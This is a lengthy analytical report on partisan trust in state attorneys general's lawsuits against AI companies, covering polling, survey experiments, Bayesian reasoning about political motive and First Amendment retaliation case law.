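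This reversal is hardly visible in the national share lacking confidence, which rose only from 62 to 67 percent because Republicans' growing confidence offset much of the Democrats' loss. The total may conceal a similar shift in a January 2026 Fox News poll, in which 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI. Fox News (2026) described that view as largely consistent since 2023, but 57 percent of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were confident.

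Attitudes to AI itself may also have changed with the election. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, surveyed 11 people a day from April 2024, reaching 8,551 by the end of May 2026. Average support for further development fell over the period, but from December 2024 it was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Trump had won the election a month earlier but had not yet taken office, so new policies can't have caused the switch. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their party holds federal power. The evidence is fairly noisy because each month's sample was only about 330 people, divided between the parties. The sample also came from an online panel that did not perfectly represent the country.

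Concern about AI fits this explanation less well. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while Biden was president, and then to 51 percent in 2025. Three-quarters of the increase came before Trump's return. But Republicans' concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, as the explanation would predict.

Even the reversal in confidence may reflect reactions to policy rather than party loyalty. Trump opposed slowing AI development, so a Democrat who wanted strict rules had a reason to lose confidence in the government regardless of the president's party. Polls taken before and after one change of president can't separate these explanations. A better test would be a Democratic president who regulated lightly or a Republican who regulated strictly.

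Democrats and Republicans have also diverged in their confidence in AI companies, although elections don't change who runs those companies. In 2024, about 60 percent of each party doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the share was 65 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

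Anthropic, by contrast, had a gap of only 1 point in 2026, the year Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. People may be judging AI companies partly by their relations with the president, but 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the poll, so the results cannot show whether the dispute changed its reputation.

The shift makes the October lawsuits somewhat harder to explain as pandering. Seven Republican attorneys general sued OpenAI after its reputation had improved among Republicans relative to Democrats. They may still have expected the suits to be popular, since most Republicans want more regulation.

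### Neither party owns AI

Pollsters have also asked which party would handle AI better, and the result depends mainly on whether people can reject both parties. Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans in April 2026. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that Democrats led by 42 to 29 percent among registered voters in late September, with 13 percent volunteering that there was no difference.

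AP-NORC asked at nearly the same time and found that 23 percent preferred the Democrats on AI, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Ortutay and Sanders add that only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI. Democrats may have a small advantage, but neither party has a reputation on AI that would make voters automatically trust its officials on the issue.

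Naming politicians in the question produces a much wider gap between the parties. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI, and 73 percent of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans said yes. The center calls this a relative lack of polarization because the 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues it tested. But the gap on prescription drug prices, a much older political issue, was only a point larger, so AI's newness may be limiting partisanship less than the center suggests.

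### What the polls leave out about attorneys general

None of these results concerns a state attorney general, a lawsuit against an AI company or the motives of an official who brings one. Annenberg's two 2026 questionnaires have no question on these subjects. Another pollster may have asked about them, perhaps in a single state. But the usual evidence that AI regulation is popular doesn't show whether people trust the officials who enforce it.

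People can want AI regulated and still distrust the government to do it. In early 2026, 77 percent of Democrats told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 74 percent told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. If both figures are right, at least half of Democrats held both views. Likewise, a Republican in Oregon might want strict rules for chatbots and still think the state's Democratic attorney general sued OpenAI to get attention.

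National poll questions also tend to refer to "the government" or "the U.S. government", while enforcement often depends on one elected state official. A person's opinion of that official and of the evidence in a particular case could matter more than their general view of AI.

The popularity of AI regulation does not make an attorney general's motives easier to judge, because one who sincerely wanted to protect children and one who only wanted votes would both have good reason to sue. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. Verasight found that 71 percent of people who had voted in a 2024 primary wanted significant regulation, a higher share than in any other group in its survey.

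A useful poll would describe an actual lawsuit and ask separately whether the company probably broke the law, whether the attorney general acted mainly for political advantage, and whether a successor should continue the case. Iowa and Kansas would be good places to start because both have pending suits against OpenAI, and in both a Democrat will replace the Republican who filed. Pollsters could survey the same residents before and after the handover. If confidence in the suits rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans while the complaints stayed the same, party loyalty would be a likely cause.

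## Experiments on political motives and trust in enforcement

Unlike a poll, an experiment can vary an official's party or apparent motive and keep everything else the same. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment about enforcement against an AI company. The closest evidence comes from experiments about governors, federal regulators and prosecutors.

### How much a lawsuit should change an observer's mind

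Most people who hear that a state has sued a chatbot company will never read the company's internal documents. For them, the suit itself is evidence of wrongdoing, but this evidence is weaker if the attorney general often sues companies that did nothing wrong.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the company broke the law. Among 1,000 such companies, 300 would be violators. A neutral attorney general sues 240 of the violators (80 percent) and 70 of the innocent companies (10 percent). Of the 310 companies sued, 77 percent broke the law, so a suit should raise the observer's belief from 30 to 77 percent.

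A politically motivated attorney general sues 90 percent of violators and 60 percent of innocent companies. That makes 270 suits against violators and 420 against innocent companies, so a suit should raise belief that the company broke the law only to 39 percent. This official catches more violators than the neutral one does, but also sues so many innocent companies that a suit is weak evidence of a violation.

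Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief, gives the same results. After a suit, the odds that the company broke the law equal the odds before the suit times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of a suit if the company broke the law divided by the chance of a suit if it didn't. It is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for the neutral official and 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for the political one.

Observers are rarely certain about motives. One who thinks the attorney general is equally likely to be neutral or political should end up at 51 percent. A Democrat and a Republican who read the same news and disagree only about the official could therefore reasonably reach very different conclusions about the company. A party gap in trust does not by itself show that anyone is irrational.

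If both officials sue, the ratios multiply to 12 and belief reaches 84 percent. But the ratios can be multiplied only if each official decided independently, given the facts. If the political official copied the neutral one's complaint, the second suit adds no evidence and belief should stay at 77 percent.

Independence matters even more in a large group. Eight politically motivated attorneys general who decided independently would raise belief to 92 percent. If all eight relied on one law firm's judgment, their suits would count as one, and belief would be back at 39 percent. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 share counsel, so their agreement supports a belief somewhere between 39 and 92 percent.

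Political motives can also make a suit more convincing if they give the official a reason not to file it. Suppose an attorney general sues companies allied with his or her own party in only 40 percent of cases where the accusation is true and 1 percent of cases where it is false. A suit against such a company should then raise belief in the accusation to 94 percent.

All these rates are invented, and real observers have other evidence. Someone who has read a damning internal email has less need to guess at the attorney general's reasons. People may also object to a political suit because they think singling out even a guilty company is unfair. Experiments can help separate that objection from doubt about the facts.

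### Party labels and AI

The experiments on AI and politics are related to this question but do not test trust in enforcement. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed a preregistered US experiment that varies the content of a message about AI and who delivers it. The messages concern racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs and the social effects of language models. The outcome is support for regulating AI, rather than trust in an official who enforces a regulation.

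For another experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) recruited 4,451 Americans in June 2024, divided about equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some read about Democrats using AI to deceive voters, others read about Republicans doing so, and a control group read neither. The researchers expected a party's opponents to punish it more than its supporters did, but neither group's opinion of the party fell significantly.

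Reading about deceptive uses of AI increased support for stricter regulation, including a ban on AI development. So people can want tougher rules after reading about wrongdoing, even if their view of the party involved hardly changes. But opinions of a whole party are hard to shift with one short text, and trust in a little-known attorney general might be easier to change.

A larger experiment used political messages about AI without party labels. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, or no statement.

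In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The statements changed opinion most among people who had initially disagreed with them, which reduced polarization. The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced willingness to sign a petition on the subject by about 3 points.

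These results suggest that politicians can talk about AI without splitting the public, at least when nobody knows which party they belong to. Party labels could change that. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow party lines. The survey can't show whether people took those beliefs from their party or would have held them anyway.

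Experiments on other policies show that party labels can change support for a policy. In two experiments by Ma and Miles (2025), support for a hypothetical US trade agreement fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. But Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party positions in real news reports barely changed people's policy views. Real reports usually contain more information about the policy than experimental texts do, so a large effect in an experiment may shrink when people read about an actual lawsuit.

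### A governor punishes a critic

In *Electoral costs of political retaliation*, Myers, Wander and McGrath (2025) describe the experiment closest to politically motivated enforcement. They wrote a mock newspaper report in which a state's largest business criticizes a bill that the governor plans to sign. They ran the experiment with 528 people in February 2024 and repeated it with 490 others in April.

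Participants read about a governor from their own party or the opposing party. In one version the governor only stood by the bill, and in another he also denounced the business. In the retaliation version he removed the company's tax benefits "in order to hurt the business' profits", urged a boycott and introduced legislation to block its future opportunities.

Denouncing the company made no measurable difference, but retaliation reduced support for the governor from both parties. The table shows the effect of retaliation on willingness to vote for his re-election, on a scale from −10 to +10.

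| Participants | Governor from their own party | Governor from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −4.84 | −2.03 |
| Republicans | −3.14 | −2.44 |

Myers and colleagues did not find that people forgave their own party's governor more readily, or that Republicans were more forgiving than Democrats, though they had expected both. People in the governor's party seemed to react more strongly than opponents, but that difference is only suggestive. Opponents' scores also had less room to fall, because they were already unlikely to vote for the governor.

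Retaliation lowered approval of the governor's actions by about 5 points, as much as belonging to the other party did. Party mattered more than retaliation for voting. A governor from the participant's own party scored nearly 7 points higher, and retaliation did not cancel that advantage. A politician in a safe state might therefore lose a lot of goodwill by retaliating and still win.

These numbers don't apply directly to an AI lawsuit. The mock report told participants that the governor meant to hurt the company, and nobody accused the company of breaking a law. An attorney general who sues over a chatbot can at least point to an alleged violation, and the public has to guess at the motive. The experiment shows that people in both parties dislike open retaliation, but not that they will recognize retaliation when an official presents it as consumer protection.

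Participants' reactions may also depend on which company is targeted. *The Rule of Law in Red and Blue* argues that hostility between the parties leads people to tolerate or even welcome political interference in law enforcement. The business in the mock report was anonymous, so participants had little reason to hate it. They might be more forgiving of a governor who punished a company whose chief executive had spent heavily to elect the other party's president.

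### The same evidence under two presidents

Federal regulators provide a cleaner test of whether people discount evidence because of who presents it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the same science to defend spraying citrus crops with antibiotics under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, could therefore truthfully attribute the same findings to either administration.

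The sample was 5,566 Democrats. Of those who read that Biden's EPA had defended the spraying, 28.6 percent wanted it to stay legal, compared with 21.1 percent of those who read that Trump's EPA had. The Trump group also trusted the agency's scientific evaluation less. Calling the agency "the relevant regulatory agency" instead of the EPA made no difference, so the effect did not depend on the EPA's reputation.

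Participants could also divide a $1 bonus between themselves and a nonpartisan organization that opposed the spraying. The Trump group donated 39.4 percent and the Biden group 34.3 percent. But in a separate survey a few days later, the two groups valued an $8 gift card for orange juice about equally, at $1.69 and $1.61. Distrust of the regulator increased donations to its critics by a few cents but did not, on average, make people value the product less.

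The experiment is useful for AI enforcement because Democrats found identical evidence less persuasive under a Republican president. Burnitt and colleagues studied only Democrats because they could not recruit enough Republicans, so the experiment can't show whether Republicans would discount Biden's EPA as much.

Trump is also an extreme case of an opposing politician. A Democrat might reasonably think that his administration was more willing than Biden's to approve a risky pesticide, in which case the president's name is evidence of how the agency weighs risks. Few voters know that much about an attorney general from another state, so a party label alone would probably have a smaller effect.

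Whether the claim is about safety or danger could matter too. The EPA was defending a practice as safe, while an attorney general who sues an AI company is alleging danger. People who worry about AI may be quicker to believe a claim of danger, whoever makes it.

### Can a prosecutor answer the charge of politics?

Trump loudly alleged that his federal prosecution was politically motivated. *Trump's Prosecution in the Court of Public Opinion* describes a preregistered experiment in which 3,000 Republicans and independents watched one-minute videos of Trump or of Jack Smith, the special counsel prosecuting him.

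One of the researchers writes in Lawfare that Smith's video made people less likely, on average, to think the prosecution was politically motivated. But PsyPost reports that only people who did not already support Trump came to see the prosecution as more neutral, while Trump's supporters liked Smith much less after hearing from him. Trump's video had little effect, probably because most participants had already heard his complaints many times.

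An attorney general may have an easier task, since few people have strong feelings about a chatbot company and most know little about the official suing it. Explanations from officials have raised trust in at least one other contested area, elections. Gaudette et al. showed people factual videos by state and local election officials about how elections work. Trust rose among Democrats, Republicans and independents, including those who had started with the least. It probably helped that the videos explained a procedure without accusing anyone. An attorney general could similarly publish an explanation of how the office chose its case.

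People can support a prosecution even if they think it is political. The New Republic described polling after Trump's indictment in which Americans held both views.

Polarization Research Lab's *Holding Trump Accountable Has Not Threatened American Democracy* (2023) found that attitudes toward democracy, political violence and the other party also changed little, if at all, after the indictment, and not for long. The study compared attitudes over time and was not an experiment, so other events could have masked an effect. Still, if indicting a former president had so little visible effect, a suit over a chatbot is unlikely to damage general faith in the law.

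### Officials who act against their own party's interest

An attorney general who sues a company allied with his or her own party should be unusually believable, as the 94 percent example shows. No randomized experiment seems to have tested this for any kind of law enforcement. Ma and Miles varied what each party thought of a trade agreement, but none of the officials in their study gave up a political advantage. In the experiment by Myers and colleagues, a governor from the participant's own party attacked a critic, which served the governor's interest.

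The effect might also be weaker in practice than in the formula, because the public has to know about the alliance. A Republican suit against Elon Musk's xAI would be easy to recognize as a suit against an ally. A suit against a company that had quietly given money to the attorney general's party would look like any other case unless reporters mentioned the donation. Supporters of the attorney general's party might also resent the suit as disloyal while opponents applauded it, leaving average trust roughly unchanged.

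### Party patterns in attorney general litigation

When state attorneys general sue the federal government, the president is almost always from the other party. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, keeps a database of these suits. Democratic attorneys general filed 155 suits against the first Trump administration and Republicans filed four, Cronkite News (2025) reported. Under Biden, Republicans filed 122 and Democrats eight. Over the two terms, attorneys general from the party opposing the president filed 96 percent of the suits.

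In The Economist's *State attorneys-general are shaping national policy* (2024), Nolette said that Democratic attorneys general sued the federal government more often in Trump's first four years than in the previous 16 years. James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, described the suits in the same article as expertly coordinated to win partisan victories.

A lopsided count means that an observer learns little from the fact that a Democrat sued Trump. In the terms of the earlier example, a suit has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the official would have sued almost regardless of its merit. The count doesn't prove that the suits lacked merit, since a president may well do more that the other party's lawyers consider illegal.

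Older records look much less partisan. Lemos and Quinn studied the briefs that states filed from 1979 to 2013 in Supreme Court cases to which they were not parties. States agreed far more often than they disagreed, and until near the end of the period most briefs that several states signed together were bipartisan. If party had driven these filings, Democrats would mostly have signed with Democrats and opposed Republicans.

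Later work is more pessimistic. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* concludes that attorneys general and certain categories of state litigation are fairly polarized. *State Attorneys General (2025)* goes further, calling attorneys general "Agents of Partisan Polarization" in its subtitle.

Suits against companies may not follow the same pattern, because a president belongs to a party and most companies don't. In 2018 Nolette warned in the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin that bipartisan consumer work, such as the states' opioid investigation, would weaken if attorneys general divided along party lines. Eight years later, 42 attorneys general from both parties were jointly investigating OpenAI, so bipartisan work on AI has not weakened much so far.

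The partisan suits could plausibly still hurt the consumer cases indirectly, though this is untested. A Republican who knows a Democratic attorney general mainly for suing Trump may distrust the same official's case against a chatbot company, even if the office's consumer lawyers had nothing to do with the Trump suits.

### Do companies comply less with partisan enforcers?

No study seems to have measured whether companies comply less when they think an enforcer is partisan. The experiments above measure the opinions of voters and consumers. A company, unlike them, already knows a good deal about its own conduct, so it does not need to infer from the lawsuit whether it broke the law. It wants to know how likely it is to lose in court and how much fighting the case would cost.

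An official's political motive could make a company more likely to fight an investigation or more likely to settle. If the company expects a judge to see a politically motivated case as weak, it may refuse to hand over documents. But an official who wants headlines may be less likely to accept a quiet resolution and more willing to embarrass the company, which gives it a reason to settle early.

Researchers could compare how long companies take to answer investigative demands, and how often they challenge them, when the demands come from attorneys general of one party or both. The comparison would be rough because bipartisan groups probably choose stronger cases. It would be better to give lawyers who advise companies the same hypothetical demand, vary who sent it, and ask whether they would tell a client to comply, negotiate or fight.

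### An experiment on AI enforcement

*Ad Machina*, a 2024 survey experiment with about 2,500 Americans, is the experiment on AI that comes closest to the question of partisan officials. It was designed to test whether people are more willing to hand government decisions to AI when the other party holds office. It treats AI as a possible substitute for partisan officials, not as a product that those officials police.

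The October 2026 suits against OpenAI would allow a direct test. Because the complaints share long passages, researchers could choose one that appears in both Arizona's and Iowa's and truthfully attribute it to either Kris Mayes, a Democrat, or Brenna Bird, a Republican. As in the EPA experiment, only the official would differ between versions of the same evidence. Participants should come from other states, where fewer people already have an opinion of Mayes or Bird.

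The researchers would also vary the coalition. One version would mention only Mayes or only Bird. Another would add that an attorney general from the other party sued on the same day. A third would also say that the two states use the same lawyers and that much of the text of their suits is identical. If people update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, learning of the other party's suit should make them more confident that a violation occurred, and learning of the shared lawyers should remove some of that added confidence.

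A separate group would read the passage with no party or name attached. Without this group, a gap between Democrats and Republicans could mean either that people trust their own party's official more than usual or that they trust the other party's official less.

Participants would answer these questions:

- How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that the company broke the law?
- Do you trust this attorney general to handle the case fairly?
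- Should a court order the company to pay a penalty and change its product?
- Did the attorney general act mainly for political advantage?

The question about political advantage should come last, since it could create a suspicion that participants didn't already have. Researchers should also avoid asking people directly whether the official's party changed their mind, because such questions can be misleading. In Barari et al. (2025), Trump's indictment appeared to help him when pollsters asked Republican primary voters how it had changed their support, but it appeared to lower his support by 1.6 percentage points when the question was how they would have voted without it.

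The experiment would need a large sample of roughly 5,500 Democrats and Republicans. That includes about 780 people for each combination of coalition version and own-party or other-party official, plus a group that sees no party. These numbers assume that about half of participants support the remedy, and that the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting whether the other party's involvement narrows by 10 points the gap in support between people who share the official's party and people who don't. Testing each party separately would take about twice as many participants.

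Party is only a rough proxy for motive, so a second experiment should vary motive more directly. It would describe one attorney general's complaint against a fictional chatbot company and change only whether the company's chief executive had donated to the attorney general's party, the opposing party or neither. If people believe the complaint most when the chief executive had donated to the attorney general's party, their inference is consistent with Bayes' rule. If only the attorney general's party affects their answers, they are probably just siding with their own party.

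## How courts treat claims of political motive

An attorney general who sues a chatbot company to win votes hasn't broken the law. Elected officials are supposed to care what voters think, and courts don't normally dismiss a sound case because it also helps the official politically. They intervene when the official has a motive that the Constitution forbids. For AI companies, the most important forbidden motive is a wish to punish or suppress speech.

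### What a target has to prove

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for what they say, even by means that would otherwise be legal. Texas's attorney general, for example, can demand documents from anyone who may have material relevant to a possible violation of the state's consumer protection statute, but not as punishment for an article he disliked.

In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*, a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Judge Edwards (2025) wrote that a target who claims retaliation has to prove three things. The First Amendment must protect what the target said or did. The official must have responded with something that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again. And the speech must have caused the official to act.

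Causation is often the hardest part to prove, because officials can have several motives at once. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), a case about an arrest, the Supreme Court required proof that the official would not have acted if the target had kept quiet. An attorney general who resents a company's criticism but has also received many complaints from parents would probably have sued anyway.

Courts also consider the strength of the official's case. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court held that people who claim a criminal prosecution was retaliatory must show that the charges lacked probable cause. The federal appeals court that covers Florida extended this rule to civil suits in *DeMartini v. Town of Gulf Stream* (2019). So if Florida has reasonable grounds for a civil suit against an AI company, a federal claim that the suit is retaliatory will generally fail, even if the attorney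 general's public statements suggest a political motive.

The rule does not fit investigative demands well, because attorneys general can issue them without probable cause. This may be one reason the most successful targets in recent cases were fighting demands for documents rather than lawsuits.

### Press statements as evidence

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported on November 16, 2023, that ads for companies such as Apple and IBM had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued on November 20. The same day, Texas's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of Media Matters for possible consumer fraud. His office then demanded records of the group's funding, its reporting process and its communications with advertisers.

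Paxton's press release called Media Matters "a radical anti-free speech organization", referred to "the schemes of radical left-wing organizations", and tied the investigation to the group's reporting. In an interview, he urged other attorneys general to investigate the group. The trial judge treated all of this as evidence of retaliation and barred Paxton from enforcing the demand while the case continued. The appeals court upheld that order in May 2025.

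The group also had detailed evidence of harm. Edwards noted that its editors had declined to publish two of the reporter's articles and that other organizations had become warier of working with it.

The ruling is a weaker warning to attorneys general than it looks. Paxton never disputed that his investigation was retaliatory, so the appeals court did not have to weigh his insults against a serious denial. The judges would have had a harder case if an official had denied the charge and produced consumer complaints.

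Exxon Mobil, which had more conservative support, lost a similar case. The Democratic attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts were investigating whether the company had misled the public about climate change, and Exxon said they wanted to punish its views. Texas supported Exxon in a 2016 brief, arguing that silencing a company with such a demand "harms everyone", words that Edwards later quoted against Paxton. Exxon relied heavily on a press conference that the attorneys general had held with Al Gore. In 2018 a federal judge in New York found the accusation of bad faith implausible and dismissed the suit.

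Paxton's own words helped defeat his demand, which gives some support to James Tierney's warning that judges will stop deferring to attorneys general who grandstand. But the Exxon ruling suggests that judges will tolerate a good deal of political theater if the official has a plausible suspicion of fraud.

Missouri's Andrew Bailey also investigated Media Matters over the article about X, and a court blocked his demand too. The D.C. Circuit (2025) noted this in a later case about the Federal Trade Commission, which had demanded the group's budgets, its studies of online advertising, and the data and code behind them. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* describes public statements in which the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and others attacked "progressives" and "leftists". Judge Sparkle Sooknanan called the case "a straightforward First Amendment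 violation" and blocked the commission's demand, and the commission appealed.

### Threats against a middleman

An official can also violate the First Amendment by threatening one company to silence someone else. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers, under Democratic governor Andrew Cuomo. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun rights group, accused her of offering in 2018 to go easy on insurers' violations unrelated to the NRA if they stopped doing business with it. Several companies signed consent decrees and cut ties with the NRA, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo*. The law firm Rieders Travis reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, agreed to a $5 million fine.

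In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation. Vullo could criticize the NRA as much as she liked but could not threaten insurers with enforcement to suppress its message. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the more direct an official's authority over a company, the less free the company will feel to ignore her. Attorneys general have a lot of direct authority over companies that sell to consumers.

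Some of the insurance in the case was illegal, but the Court held that this did not excuse the alleged threats. An attorney general who finds a genuine violation by a chatbot company therefore can't offer to overlook it in exchange for friendlier answers about a politician.

The NRA has gained less from the unanimous ruling than one might expect. The justices assumed that its allegations were true, and Vullo replied that nobody had tested them. In 2025 an appeals court found her immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Such immunity does not stop a judge from ordering an official to drop a threat, which is probably what an AI company would want most.

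### The difficulty of proving selective enforcement

A company might admit that the accusation against it is plausible but ask why officials haven't pursued its rivals too. OpenAI has come close to making this complaint. Unequal treatment is a weak legal defense, though, because officials can't pursue every violation and courts presume that they choose their cases honestly.

The leading case is *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offenses in Los Angeles showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases their lawyers' office had closed in one year. The Supreme Court said this wasn't enough to obtain the prosecutors' files. The defendants first needed some evidence that the government could have prosecuted similar people of other races and had not. To win, they would also have had to prove that the government chose them for a discriminatory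 reason.

*Armstrong* was a criminal case, but courts apply much the same test to civil enforcement. OpenAI would need to find a rival that made similar promises to parents, caused similar injuries and was known to the attorney general. It would then have to show that the attorney general spared the rival for a forbidden reason, such as the rival's political views. OpenAI's larger market share would be a lawful reason to sue it first.

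The best evidence of favoritism would often be in the attorney general's files, which a company can't get without already having some evidence. Failed claims of selective enforcement are therefore hard to interpret. A court that rejects one has usually found that the company lacked proof, which doesn't mean the official was impartial.

### Getting into court before the state enforces a demand

In most states, a company that ignores an investigative demand faces no penalty until the attorney general asks a court to enforce it. Officials have therefore argued that a company cannot sue before then because it has not yet been harmed.

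After Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded documents from Twitter and four other technology companies. Twitter sued him in California, alleging retaliation. In 2022 the federal appeals court there ruled that the suit was premature, because Paxton could not enforce the demand without going to court and anything Twitter had done in response was voluntary. The court also said Twitter had been vague about how the demand had affected its speech.

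The Supreme Court rejected much of this reasoning four years later in a case from the other side of politics. First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. The state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force" and warned consumers about such centers. He then demanded the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of many of First Choice's donors. According to *First Choice Decision Analysis* (2026), by the anti-abortion legal group Americans United for Life, his office had received no complaints from the public about First Choice.

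In April 2026 the Court held unanimously that First Choice could sue in federal court at once. It compared the unenforced demand to "a sword of Damocles", according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision*. Donors had reason to stay away as long as the state might learn their names. A promise to keep the names confidential did not remove the harm, because the state would still have them.

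The Court returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether New Jersey's demand was legal or why Platkin had issued it. Townhall, a conservative outlet, quotes First Choice's lawyers complaining that the day after the ruling, the state went back to its own courts to enforce the demand.

| Case | Official | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022) | Republican attorney general of Texas | Social media company that had banned Trump | Court dismissed the suit as premature |
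| *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) | New York regulator under a Democratic governor | Gun rights group | Allegations described a violation, but the regulator was later found immune from damages |
| *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025) | Republican attorney general of Texas | Left-leaning media monitor | Court blocked the demand while the case continued |
| *First Choice v. Davenport* (2026) | New Jersey attorney general appointed by a Democratic governor | Religious pregnancy centers | Target could challenge the demand in federal court immediately |

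Officials of both parties have had difficulty in these cases, and both Supreme Court rulings were unanimous. The ACLU, which supports abortion rights, backed First Choice's right to sue. The First Choice case also shows that an unelected attorney general can be accused of political motives.

The law firm King & Spalding expects the ruling to help businesses as well as nonprofits. Its *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) suggests that companies ask whether the stated reason for a demand is a pretext, and whether they could challenge it in a federal court less familiar to the enforcer. But a technology company has no anonymous donors to frighten away, so it would need better evidence than Twitter had to show how the demand itself discourages speech.

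King & Spalding also expects regulators to write their demands more carefully. More careful drafting could protect companies from needlessly broad requests, but it could also help officials hide a bad motive.

### A demand about a chatbot's opinion of a president

A company could easily argue causation in a challenge to Bailey's letters about chatbots that ranked Trump last on antisemitism. Bailey gave the ranking as the reason for the inquiry in the letters, and he promised in his press statement to "aggressively push back against this new wave of censorship targeted at our President", as Platformer reported. The company would probably not need his private emails to argue that he objected to an opinion.

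Bailey asked only for voluntary compliance, so a company might have more trouble proving that he did enough to deter it from speaking. But he also raised the possibility of a consumer fraud case, and the *Vullo* ruling covers informal threats.

Bailey's best answer would be that he was investigating false advertising. The appeals court in the Twitter case came close to endorsing a version of this argument when its first opinion suggested that Twitter's claims about its editorial fairness might be misleading commercial speech. The court removed that language in December 2022, according to the RCFP, a press freedom group that had objected to it. This left the question open, so an attorney general with better evidence than Bailey's could still make the argument.

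Courts also cannot consider a claim of political motive unless someone sues. If a company quietly changed its chatbot because an attorney general threatened it, users who wanted the old answers would struggle to sue because they would have to prove that the threat caused the change. Missouri had a similar problem when it sued the Biden administration. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the state and its fellow plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries.

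### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, which the Supreme Court has not decided. The argument for protection is that people choose the training data and write the instructions that shape the answers, somewhat as an editor shapes a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. But Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if a company left the choices to an AI.

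The argument against protecting a chatbot's output as speech is that nobody at the company chose the words, and often nobody there could have predicted them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, hearing the suit over a Florida boy's suicide, declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage. But she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive the output. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

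If a chatbot's output is speech, a company would have a strong retaliation claim against a demand like Missouri's. If it isn't, the company would need to point to another protected act, such as its employees' decision to have the chatbot discuss presidents in a particular way. The more deliberately the company chose the chatbot's answers, the stronger its free speech claim would be, but the weaker its claim to sell a neutral product.

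Users' right to receive information could fill this gap. A Missourian who asks a chatbot about Trump has an interest in an answer that no official has bullied the company into changing, even if the software itself has no rights. This right is arguably the better basis for protection because it does not depend on how much of the answer the company planned.

### A suit over false promises to parents

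Florida's case against OpenAI shows why a suit over safety claims is harder to defeat by alleging a political motive. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that before Attorney General James Uthmeier sued in June, he opened an investigation that later expanded to possible criminal charges. On September 28, five weeks before an election for his office, he asked the court for a temporary injunction.

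Even if Uthmeier timed the request to help his campaign, OpenAI would still have to identify the protected speech he was punishing. The obvious candidate, its statement that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, is a claim made to sell a product. The First Amendment does not protect such claims if they are false or misleading, and the purpose of the lawsuit is to decide whether this one is false.

Uthmeier's public statements would also help OpenAI less than Paxton's helped Media Matters. His line "Stop calling it safe", reported from the announcement by Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*, attacks a sales claim. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that he also said the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology. Both remarks are about whether the product is dangerous, which a court can examine, and not about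 ChatGPT's politics.

The outcome could change if an attorney general announced that he was suing to teach a company not to fund his opponent, because the company could point to its political spending as the protected speech. Even then, strong evidence that the company had lied to parents would probably save the suit in Florida because of the probable cause rule.

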